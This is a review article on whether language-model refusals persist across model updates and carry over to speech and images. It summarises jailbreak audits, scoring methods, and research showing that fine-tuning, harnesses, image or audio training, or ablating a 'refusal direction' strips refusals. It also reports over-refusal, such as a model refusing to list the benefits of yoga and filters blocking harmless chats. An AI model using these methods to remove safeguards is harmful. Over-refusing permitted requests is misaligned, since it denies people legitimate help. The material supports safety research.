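# Whether chatbot refusals survive model updates and carry over to speech, images and video

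## How chatbots refuse and how refusal is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Answering some requests would help users harm themselves or someone else, and companies train their models to refuse these requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asks. Companies teach models to refuse mostly with written examples, but many newer models also take in speech, images and video. Companies also replace their models with newer versions, often within months.

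### Teaching a model to refuse

A model learns to refuse consistently during post-training, the stage that teaches it how to behave after a larger first stage has given it language and knowledge. Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For a long time, the grading of sensitive requests was close to binary. The model was rewarded for answering if the company's policy permitted the request and for refusing if the policy forbade it.

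*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of where this fails. The OpenAI team put the same technical question about pyrotechnics, in two wordings, to o3, a model that OpenAI had trained in the older way. o3 answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one in a single sentence. Two prompts are weak evidence, but they illustrate a model reacting more to how a request sounds than to what an answer would reveal. Refusals that depend on how a request sounds are unreliable when the wording or the medium changes.

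Their alternative, safe completion, bases training on the safety of the reply instead of the request. Fine-tuning shows the model three kinds of response: a full answer when the request is harmless, high-level guidance without operational detail when the content is sensitive, and a polite refusal with a short reason and some alternatives when even partial help would be unsafe. In reinforcement learning, each reply then gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. To illustrate with made-up values, dangerous instructions with *s* = 0 get a reward of 0, however useful they are. A curt refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 gets 0.1, while a general overview that omits the dangerous part, with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, gets 0.6. The model learns to give the harmless part of an answer wherever there is one, and many of those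 replies contain no refusal.

OpenAI has used safe-completion training since GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. To isolate the effect of this training, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs, and the other model's in 30%. On a larger set, automatic graders rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its failures tended to be milder. This complicates comparisons between versions, because a newer model may refuse far less often and be just as safe.

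### Layers around the model

Trained refusal is one of several things that can stop a harmful reply. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. A consumer app may add other protections, such as age checks and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's message. The app also determines which model the user gets. Developers who build their own products reach the model through an API, a programming interface that usually has fewer of these protections.

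A filter's block and a model's refusal can be hard to tell apart, but one can change without the other. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated them by checking whether the model had written a reply declining the request or the system had returned an error or nothing. In text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini 2.5's were system blocks. When the two systems were asked to produce images, every refusal was a system block. A company can therefore retrain a model and leave the blocking as it was, or fix a fault without changing the model. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed them by updating claude.ai's system prompt, so developers who call the models without that prompt do not get the fix.

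Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) at McGill University give the clearest view of the layers in *Online Harms AI Audit*. They ran the same kind of attack through developer access and through the public web chat. An attacker model opened each conversation on an innocuous topic and steered it, over at most 20 turns, towards one of ten harmful goals, in English or French. Another model scored the replies. In 145 of 420 valid runs in May and June 2026, the chatbot produced the harmful content in full.

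The products varied widely around that 35% average. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way in 2% of API runs, and in the web chat in 3% of French and 10% of English runs, so its resistance seems to come from the model. Gemini gave way in 62% of runs through the API and 67% on the web, so the app added essentially no protection. Meta AI had no public API at the time. Its web chat gave way in only 5% of runs, because a filter stopped 87% of the conversations outright. ChatGPT gave way in 62% of runs through the API and 38% on the web, but the models were different. The API runs used GPT-5.3-chat, while the free web account mostly got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally the flagship GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the app's safeguards from that of the model.

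The samples are small, with about three runs for each combination of goal, language and access route, and in 27% of those combinations the attack worked in some runs but not in others. This noise could explain differences of a few points, but not the large contrasts. A more serious gap is that the audit did not score harmless requests, so a filter that blocked every conversation would have received a perfect score of 0%. Meta's filter fired mainly on the harmless opening messages, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours.

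The gap between API and app also appears outside safety tests. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions, mostly on general ability, to seven systems through both the API and the app. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and adjusting the system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. They did not measure refusal, but their result is a good reason not to assume that an API test describes what people encounter in the app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that many updates happen silently, so the product may also change between two tests.

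### What to count

Researchers often test refusal with jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a story or spreading it over many turns. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful reply, according to a stated judge and threshold. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model refuses. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and testing for it requires a separate set of harmless requests.

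None of these figures is enough alone. Suppose an old version of a chatbot and two possible successors each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests: refusal | Harmful requests: safe reply, no refusal | Harmful requests: harmful reply | Harmless requests: refusal | All refusals (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Successor A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
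| Successor B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 110 |

All three versions give ten harmful replies. Successor A refuses 30 fewer requests than the old version but is no more dangerous, because it gives safe replies instead. Successor B refuses 25 more requests, all of them harmless. The refusals in the last column, taken alone, would make B look like the safest model and A the most reckless. Counting only harmful replies would miss B's additional refusals of harmless requests.

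Refusals have also become harder to count. The filters around Claude Fable 5 send some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Attack success rates can also mislead because they depend on the number of tries. Most published rates count a harmful goal as reached if any one try succeeds. If each try works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *K* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when *p* is 1%, the rate is 1% for one try and about 60% for ninety, for the same attack and model. Chouldechova, Cooper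 and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a well-known comparison on a Llama 2 model, where one method scored 89% after sampling 392 replies to each request and its rival scored 31% after sampling one.

Refusal tests may include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that some, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, did not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. A model that answers such prompts has not failed, and a new version that starts to answer them may have improved.

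### Scoring a reply

To calculate each of these rates, researchers must classify individual replies, which they do in three ways. The cheapest is to search for stock phrases of refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 30 such phrases, and counts nearly every other reply of at least ten characters as a successful jailbreak. The method classified about 215,000 replies in that study at no cost. However, it mistakes a reply that apologises and then complies for a refusal, and it would count an evasion in unusual words or a safe completion with no stock phrase as a successful jailbreak.

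A second language model can act as judge instead. In many studies, including the McGill audit, the judge uses the StrongREJECT rubric. It scores a refusal 0 and rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for specificity and from 1 to 5 for convincingness. The reply's score is (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8, which ranges from 0 to 1. The McGill audit counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 0.75, while Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5. A reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, so it counts as a successful attack only under Nguyen and colleagues' threshold.

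Researchers usually check both methods against human raters, who also disagree among themselves. Two people who independently labelled replies for *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed on 89% of their judgements about compliance and 90% about refusal. The paper's main judge model matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five of its errors, it labelled a reply a successful attack when both people had judged it safe.

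Scoring methods can disagree widely, most clearly in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a judge model with the StrongREJECT rubric. The first two methods ranked this attack first of the eight, and the third ranked it last. The team read the final replies of one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. For a fictional-scenario attack, however, the classifier was stricter than the rubric judge, with a success rate of zero compared with the judge's 37.3%. Two of the three models date from 2023, but this lesson about scoring does not depend on their age.

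Better judges reduce the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 400 replies. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT did so 89.5% of the time. On a harder set without plain refusals, about a third of the replies that JailbreakBench, a popular judge, marked as jailbreaks were failed attempts according to the human labels. Both sets were in English, and each came from researchers who had also proposed one of the six judges.

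Partial compliance is hard to capture in any yes-or-no score. Mu's raters could call an attack failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu then counted partial successes as successes. But a reply that gives part of what someone asked for may be either a partly successful attack or an exemplary safe completion, depending on whether that part is dangerous. A search for refusal phrases cannot detect that danger.

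Even an accurate judge can give a misleading comparison of two models. If α is the true share of successful attacks, the measured share will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones for the first system, the measured rate is 46%, but if it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second, the rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe habit peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance. A new version that only phrases its safe replies differently could therefore look more dangerous than the one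 it replaces.

These methods address two questions. The first is whether refusal persists when the model changes. Comparing the old and new versions on the same requests would show this. The second is whether refusal taught mostly in writing holds when the same request arrives as sound or pictures. This question applies both to models that use an encoder, a network that turns sound or pictures into vectors the language model can read, and to omni-models, which are trained on text, audio and images together.

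## How a model update can change refusal

Whether refusal survives an update depends on what the company changed. A new version may have a new base model, new post-training data, a revised policy on what to refuse, a different default reasoning effort, a new system prompt or new outside filters. The base model, data and policy affect refusal through training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Companies can change the reasoning effort, system prompt and filters at any time without changing the weights.

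### What an update may alter

A base model has been through only the first, large stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and it refuses little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests. The figures were 0% and 2.1% for the chat models that Meta and Google had built on those bases. A company that moves to a new base model therefore has to train it to refuse again, and the same training may not produce the same behaviour. Outsiders can compare base models when a developer releases the weights. With a closed model, they depend on the company to disclose whether a new version has a new base or only new post-training.

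Post-training data affect refusal directly through sample refusals and graded replies, as when OpenAI replaced many refusals with safe completions. They can also affect it by accident, through examples meant to teach something else. In an extreme case, researchers at UNSW Sydney trained older models to write like drunk people. Markovic (2026) reports in *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets* that GPT-4 then complied with 41% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 21% when it was only prompted to use the style. Companies seldom publish their post-training data, so outsiders can usually only infer a change in the data from the model's replies.

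If a company loosens its written policy to allow frank fiction about violence, for example, the model should refuse those requests less often and other requests about as often as before. Even if the company publishes the policy, outsiders still have to test how closely the model follows it.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, and the default effort setting controls how much. A model that starts to comply can change course while reasoning and refuse, as some of the audio models described below did. A lower default could therefore lead to fewer refusals, although the study of those audio models did not vary the effort setting. Developers can often change the setting through the API, but an app may not show it.

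The effect of a system prompt depends on the model that receives it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, disabled part of the refusal mechanism in several open models, then tested them with and without their default system prompts. Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama's prompt contained explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's did not, but further tests suggested that this alone did not explain the difference. A prompt that strengthens refusal in one version of a model may therefore do little in the next. Some companies publish their system prompts, but when a company does not, users have no reliable way to see a change.

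Adding a filter does not change the model's own refusals, but outsiders often cannot tell a block by the filter from a refusal by the model, so they may not know which has changed.

Refusal can change even when nobody has updated the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without each of five science-agent harnesses. A harness is software that gives a model instructions, tools and several steps in which to use them. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply to 2% of the plainly worded requests in at least one of three tries. The figure was 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent, but still 2% inside STELLA. An adaptive attack, which rewrites a request based on the model's earlier replies, succeeded against GPT-5.5 for 2% of requests without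 a harness and for 38% to 60% with one. Harnesses sometimes had the opposite effect. With CACTUS, the same attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 56% to 36%.

The team could not tell which part of a harness reduced refusals. Switching off tools or memory in two harnesses made little difference. GPT-5.5 judged all the replies, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the study is better evidence that refusals were lost than that the answers were usable.

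### Intended and unintended changes

Some changes in refusal are deliberate. A company may loosen its policy on a sensitive topic, reduce over-refusal or train the model to give safe partial answers. Others are regressions that arise when the company trains the model to do something else, such as write better code or describe pictures.

A deliberate change and a regression can both appear as a drop in refusals. On the chemistry requests, GPT-5.2 refused openly 98.7% of the time and GPT-6-Luna only 46.0%, yet harmful replies averaged 1.3% and 2.7%. A large drop in refusals with almost no added harm fits a deliberate change of style, though it does not prove one. A regression would produce more harmful replies, including on topics where the policy had not changed. Outsiders need results for each topic from before and after the update to tell the two apart.

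### How further training weakens refusal

The best-known evidence that a chat model can lose refusals by accident comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two finished chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on various small or ordinary data sets. They then posed 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5 before and after the extra training.

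| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, with no harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | not possible | 0% → 18.8% |

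The starting figures differ because each data set came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. The results with harmless data matter more for updates, because companies always train on useful answers and have no reason to train on harmful ones. Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests.

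The training objective helps to explain the loss. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to make the sample replies more likely. For a request *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on (words or pieces of words), it minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

This formula has no term that preserves refusal, so if the data contain no harmful requests, training can change the weights that produce refusals without any penalty. Nearly every example also makes the model more likely to start answering immediately.

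### The first few words

The 2024 study by Qi, Panda and colleagues offers one explanation for why so little training can do so much damage to refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to their harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers made the Llama 2 base model begin with a refusal phrase, the share of its replies that were harmful fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had never had refusal training, but it had learned from its training text how to continue a refusal once one had begun. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its replies.

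To check whether real chat models do this, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's token probabilities differed from its base model's at each position in harmful replies. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. Once a chat model was given the first few words of a harmful answer, it was likely to continue. Attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the answer.

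Ordinary post-training does little to prevent this. People who write sample replies rarely write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start, so the grader rarely has one to penalise.

Further fine-tuning most strongly affects the opening words of a reply, which refusal depends on. A chat model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request a very low probability, so the loss is highest on those tokens and the first updates change their probabilities most. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

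Later work has kept this account but narrowed it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through replies. The longer the reply, the more clearly the model's internal representations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content. The model can thus still recognize harm internally well past the first words, even if it often fails to refuse there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but its training method teaches a model to write a short assessment and a decision before it answers. The changes from training then cluster around the decision instead of the opening words. Reliance on the first few words therefore seems to result from how companies train models, and a new version trained differently need not share it.

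### The refusal direction

A second account concerns a model's internal activity. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

**r** = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

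The result is an arrow that leads from typical harmless requests to typical harmful ones. Removing a model's activity along it means replacing each point **x** with **x** − (**x** · **r̂**)**r̂**, where **r̂** is the same arrow scaled to length 1. The team tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the team added the arrow instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

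Refusal in those models thus depended heavily on one narrow feature, which an update could disturb while leaving most other abilities intact. However, later evidence has not fully supported the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested.

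Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful ones, impossible ones, incomplete ones and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Each set gave a different direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the direction for harmful requests left 30% to 50% of refusals in the sets that had nothing to do with safety. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. If training pushes a model the other way along such a direction, refusal and over-refusal should fall together, as they did in the image studies below.

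Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful.

### What survives the extra training

If these steps are separate, further training might remove the refusal but not the recognition. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 (*When Safety Routing Breaks*) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the released version of each model and two variants with additional refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all three versions of each model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca.

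After the update, attack success on plain harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for the released Llama model and from 7.3% to 63.6% for the released Qwen model. The variants with more refusal training rose from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%, so a rate of 0% before the update did not predict a low rate afterward. The Llama variant with 256 additional examples had the highest rate.

Training on ordinary examples can weaken a model's refusals, though examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety weaken them more. Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a few unusual examples with this conflict. But when Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the examples that conflicted least, the attack success rate still reached at least 52.7%.

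The team then looked for the refusal signal layer by layer. After the harmless training, it still grew through the middle and late layers, but a compliance signal grew faster and ended up stronger. Copying the last layer's activity from the original model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. Prompting the retrained model to open with an apology also cut attack success, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one variant and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The model still detected the harm, but that information no longer controlled how the reply began, which fits the first-words account.

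The collapse was this large partly because of the training method. The researchers retrained every weight and went through the 100 examples five times, and the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%. They also tried LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, attacks on the same model succeeded only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples, but 44.8% of the time after 5,000. A careful update may therefore weaken refusal only slightly at first and more as training continues.

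*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for such a slow start. It argues that even if the first steps of harmless training avoid the weights that matter for safety, the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards them. The first steps might avoid those weights because, among billions of weights, harmless training and refusal should involve different directions of change. Under three conditions set out in the paper, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training does 16 times the damage. This law can describe only the early stage, since attack success cannot exceed 100%. In Guo and colleagues' full retraining, attack success had already levelled off, at 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000.

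Harmful training examples seem to damage the model's internal refusal signal more than harmless ones do. When *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, activity along the refusal directions weakened and the directions shifted. But the two studies measured different things, and Guo and colleagues tested only two families of fairly small models, so it is too early to conclude that harmless training always leaves the signal intact.

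### Adding images is further training

Developers often enable a chatbot to process images by attaching an image encoder to a finished language model and fine-tuning the combination on pictures with questions and answers. This involves a lot of fine-tuning on harmless data, and the last row of the 2023 table above is a small example. Three studies from 2024 tested whether this training also weakens refusal of plain-text requests.

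In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only requests to language models and to models built from them that also accept images. On a standard set of harmful instructions, the attack success rate was 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 19.0% for MiniGPT-v2, which was built from it. The rate rose less between Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-1.5, from 3.3% to 6.5%. Retraining LLaVA without the harmful conversations that a classifier caught in its training data lowered the rate only to 5.8%. The study scored replies by phrase matching, so some of these successes may have been harmless evasions.

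Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both text and images before training and used a trained classifier to judge whether attacks succeeded. After they trained Llama 2 Chat to handle images, the average success rate of text attacks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of the test requests came from WildJailbreak, a set built around jailbreaks, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, the other set, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The model's other language abilities barely changed.

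Over-refusal also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%. Some reduction was desirable because the original Llama 2 refused so many harmless questions, but the image training also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer who looked only at over-refusal would have considered the update a great improvement.

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,800 replies themselves. All three image models they tested gave harmful replies more often than the language models they were built on. LLaVA's rate was higher than that of Vicuna, its underlying language model, by 6 percentage points on plain requests and 27.5 points with a jailbreak. Their explanation is that the models forgot how to respond to harmful requests because the image training included too few reminders.

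These are old and mostly small models. In their main experiment, Lee and Kim did not repeat the refusal training after the image stage, which a company can do before a release. The results therefore show the effect of adding a modality alone, not how a finished commercial product behaves. Some of the refusal mechanism also remains usable. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) used refusal directions taken from text to make five newer models refuse harmful images and videos, though the steering sometimes made the models more likely to refuse harmless inputs too.

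### Harmless audio training

The most detailed study of sound, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, April 2026), examines what happens when a well-meaning user trains a model further on harmless recordings. It covers three open models that already accept speech: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio 7B and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. The training used LoRA to adapt only the language model and left the audio encoders unchanged.

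The main training set, SD-QA, has 6,083 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. The team also used 6,600 synthetic recordings of factual questions, 3,000 multiple-choice questions and, for two of the models, a set with written-out reasoning. For the tests, a speech synthesiser read out 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, and a trained classifier labelled the replies.

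The researchers trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of each set. In some runs they drew the recordings at random. In others they chose the harmless recordings closest to harmful ones in an encoder's representation, measuring closeness by what the speaker said, how it sounded or both. The chosen recordings sounded unremarkable. In one, the speaker asked when the polio vaccine was developed, and the closest harmful recording was a request about hacking a company network. The table gives attack success rates for SD-QA, with the full range for random samples and the highest rate for any selection.

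| Model | AdvBench: before | AdvBench: random samples | AdvBench: highest | SafetyBench: before | SafetyBench: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 2.9–32.7% | 87.1% | 14.2% | 26.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9–24.6% | 32.1% | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2–12.3% | 37.7% | 3.4% | 24.9% |

The 87.1% figure comes from one model on one test set, after training on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests. Random samples are a better guide to ordinary training, and training on them raised attack success on AdvBench in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, which used half the recordings, Kimi-Audio became slightly safer.

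The other training sets also gave mixed results. Training on multiple-choice questions raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 71.2%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on AdvBench stayed below 2% with either those questions or the synthetic recordings. Training on the reasoning set raised AdvBench rates by less than one percentage point and lowered SafetyBench rates. In some replies, a model began to comply, then identified the problem in its written reasoning and stopped.

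Roh and colleagues argue that the most damaging kind of closeness depends on how a model passes sound to its language model. They found that closeness in meaning did the most damage to Kimi-Audio, a mixture of meaning and sound to Audio Flamingo 3, and sound to Qwen2.5-Omni. The evidence is strong for Kimi-Audio and weaker for Audio Flamingo 3. For Audio Flamingo 3, choosing recordings by closeness in the model's own encoder was only slightly more damaging than choosing at random with a quarter of the data (14.8% against 13.9%), and less damaging with three quarters (19.2% against 24.6%).

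The team also trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions, and the results support their broader point that architecture matters. With a quarter of the data, text training made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, at 2.1%, while audio training took it to 20.2%. Qwen2.5-Omni did worse after text training, at 16.4%, than after audio training, at 9.4%. The team suggests this is because Audio Flamingo 3 compresses sound into a region of the language model's input space that text-based refusal training hardly covered. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on its encoder's output almost unchanged, so speech and text share more of that space and text training directly disturbs refusal there.

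Because the encoders were frozen, a given recording produced the same encoder output before and after training, so the loss of refusal must have arisen in the language model. To trace it, Roh and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each original model from the requests it had refused and those it had answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, average activity along that direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34 in the run with 20.2% attack success, and to 8 in the run with 32.1%. General reasoning scores changed much less, by between −5.3 and +0.7 points across the three models. The team concludes that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer refused them.

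That conclusion fits Roh and colleagues' finding that a system prompt telling the retrained models to refuse harmful requests cut attack success on AdvBench to 0% for two of them and 0.6% for the third. This would be hard to explain if the models could no longer recognise harm. The measurement of the direction is less secure for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, leaving a single reply on one side of the comparison. Guo and colleagues later found much the same split between recognition and refusal in text models. This counts against Roh and colleagues' claim that the split is specific to audio models, which rests on the view that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both.

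All three audio models use encoders from the Whisper family, and one synthetic voice read every harmful request. Some of the apparent closeness in sound may therefore reflect that voice rather than harmful speech.

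## Independent tests of refusal across successive versions

### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

The most direct way to check whether an update changed refusals is to send the same prompts to the old and new versions and compare the replies one by one. Overall refusal rates are not enough, because gains and losses can cancel out. For example, both versions could refuse 950 of the same 1,000 harmful requests but differ in which ones they refuse.

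| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 920 | 30 |
| Old version answers | 30 | 20 |

Both versions refused 95% of the requests, but 30 requests were refused only by the older version and another 30 only by the newer one. If the first 30 were all about forging prescriptions and the other 30 were all about harassing a neighbour, the update would have weakened refusals on forgery and strengthened them on harassment without changing the overall rate.

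Statisticians often test paired results like these with McNemar's statistic, which ignores the requests that both versions treated alike. If *b* requests lost their refusal and *c* requests gained one, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If flips in the two directions are equally likely, a value above 3.84 occurs less than 5% of the time. In the example, the statistic is (0 − 1)² / 60, or about 0.02, which is no evidence of a net change. If 45 requests had lost their refusal and 15 had gained one, it would be (30 − 1)² / 60, or about 14.0, which is strong evidence of a net change. McNemar's test detects only net changes, so it misses balanced flips, however many there are.

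A simpler figure, the share of prompts whose outcome changed, does count balanced flips. For *n* prompts it is (*b* + *c*) / *n*, or 6% in the example. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) use "mismatch" for the share of answers that differ between two versions, which can be much larger than the net change. When they gave two versions of GPT-3.5 the same 500 counting problems, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of the answers changed.

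The choice of prompts can also distort the comparison. If testers keep only the prompts that the old version refused, *c* is zero from the start and every flip looks like a loss, while keeping only the prompts it answered makes every flip look like an improvement. A fair test therefore needs prompts that were not chosen based on one version's replies.

### Flips without an update

The response to a prompt can also switch between refusal and compliance when nobody has changed the model, because models usually choose their words partly at random and react to small differences in phrasing. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured the effect of phrasing in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For each model, the study started with about 65 requests that the model had refused, such as requests for ransomware notes and keylogger code. Heverin reworded each one 25 times, for example by giving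 the model a role, adding a hypothetical condition or asking for a different amount of detail, and labelled the 3,274 replies by hand.

GPT-4o refused 95.63% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.72%. But 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1 got at least a partial answer in one or more of the 25 wordings. If every request had been equally likely to get an answer when reworded, those shares would have been about 67% and 74%, so a minority of requests accounted for most of the answers. Requests for ransomware text succeeded most often, in 16.0% of rewordings with GPT-4o and 24.0% with GPT-4.1. No rewording of a request for malware code succeeded with either model.

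Some of these flips may have been reasonable, because several rewordings asked for a more abstract or explicitly non-operational description, which is a milder request than the original. A model that refuses to write a ransomware note can still reasonably explain in general terms what such notes contain, but Heverin's coding could count that explanation as partial compliance.

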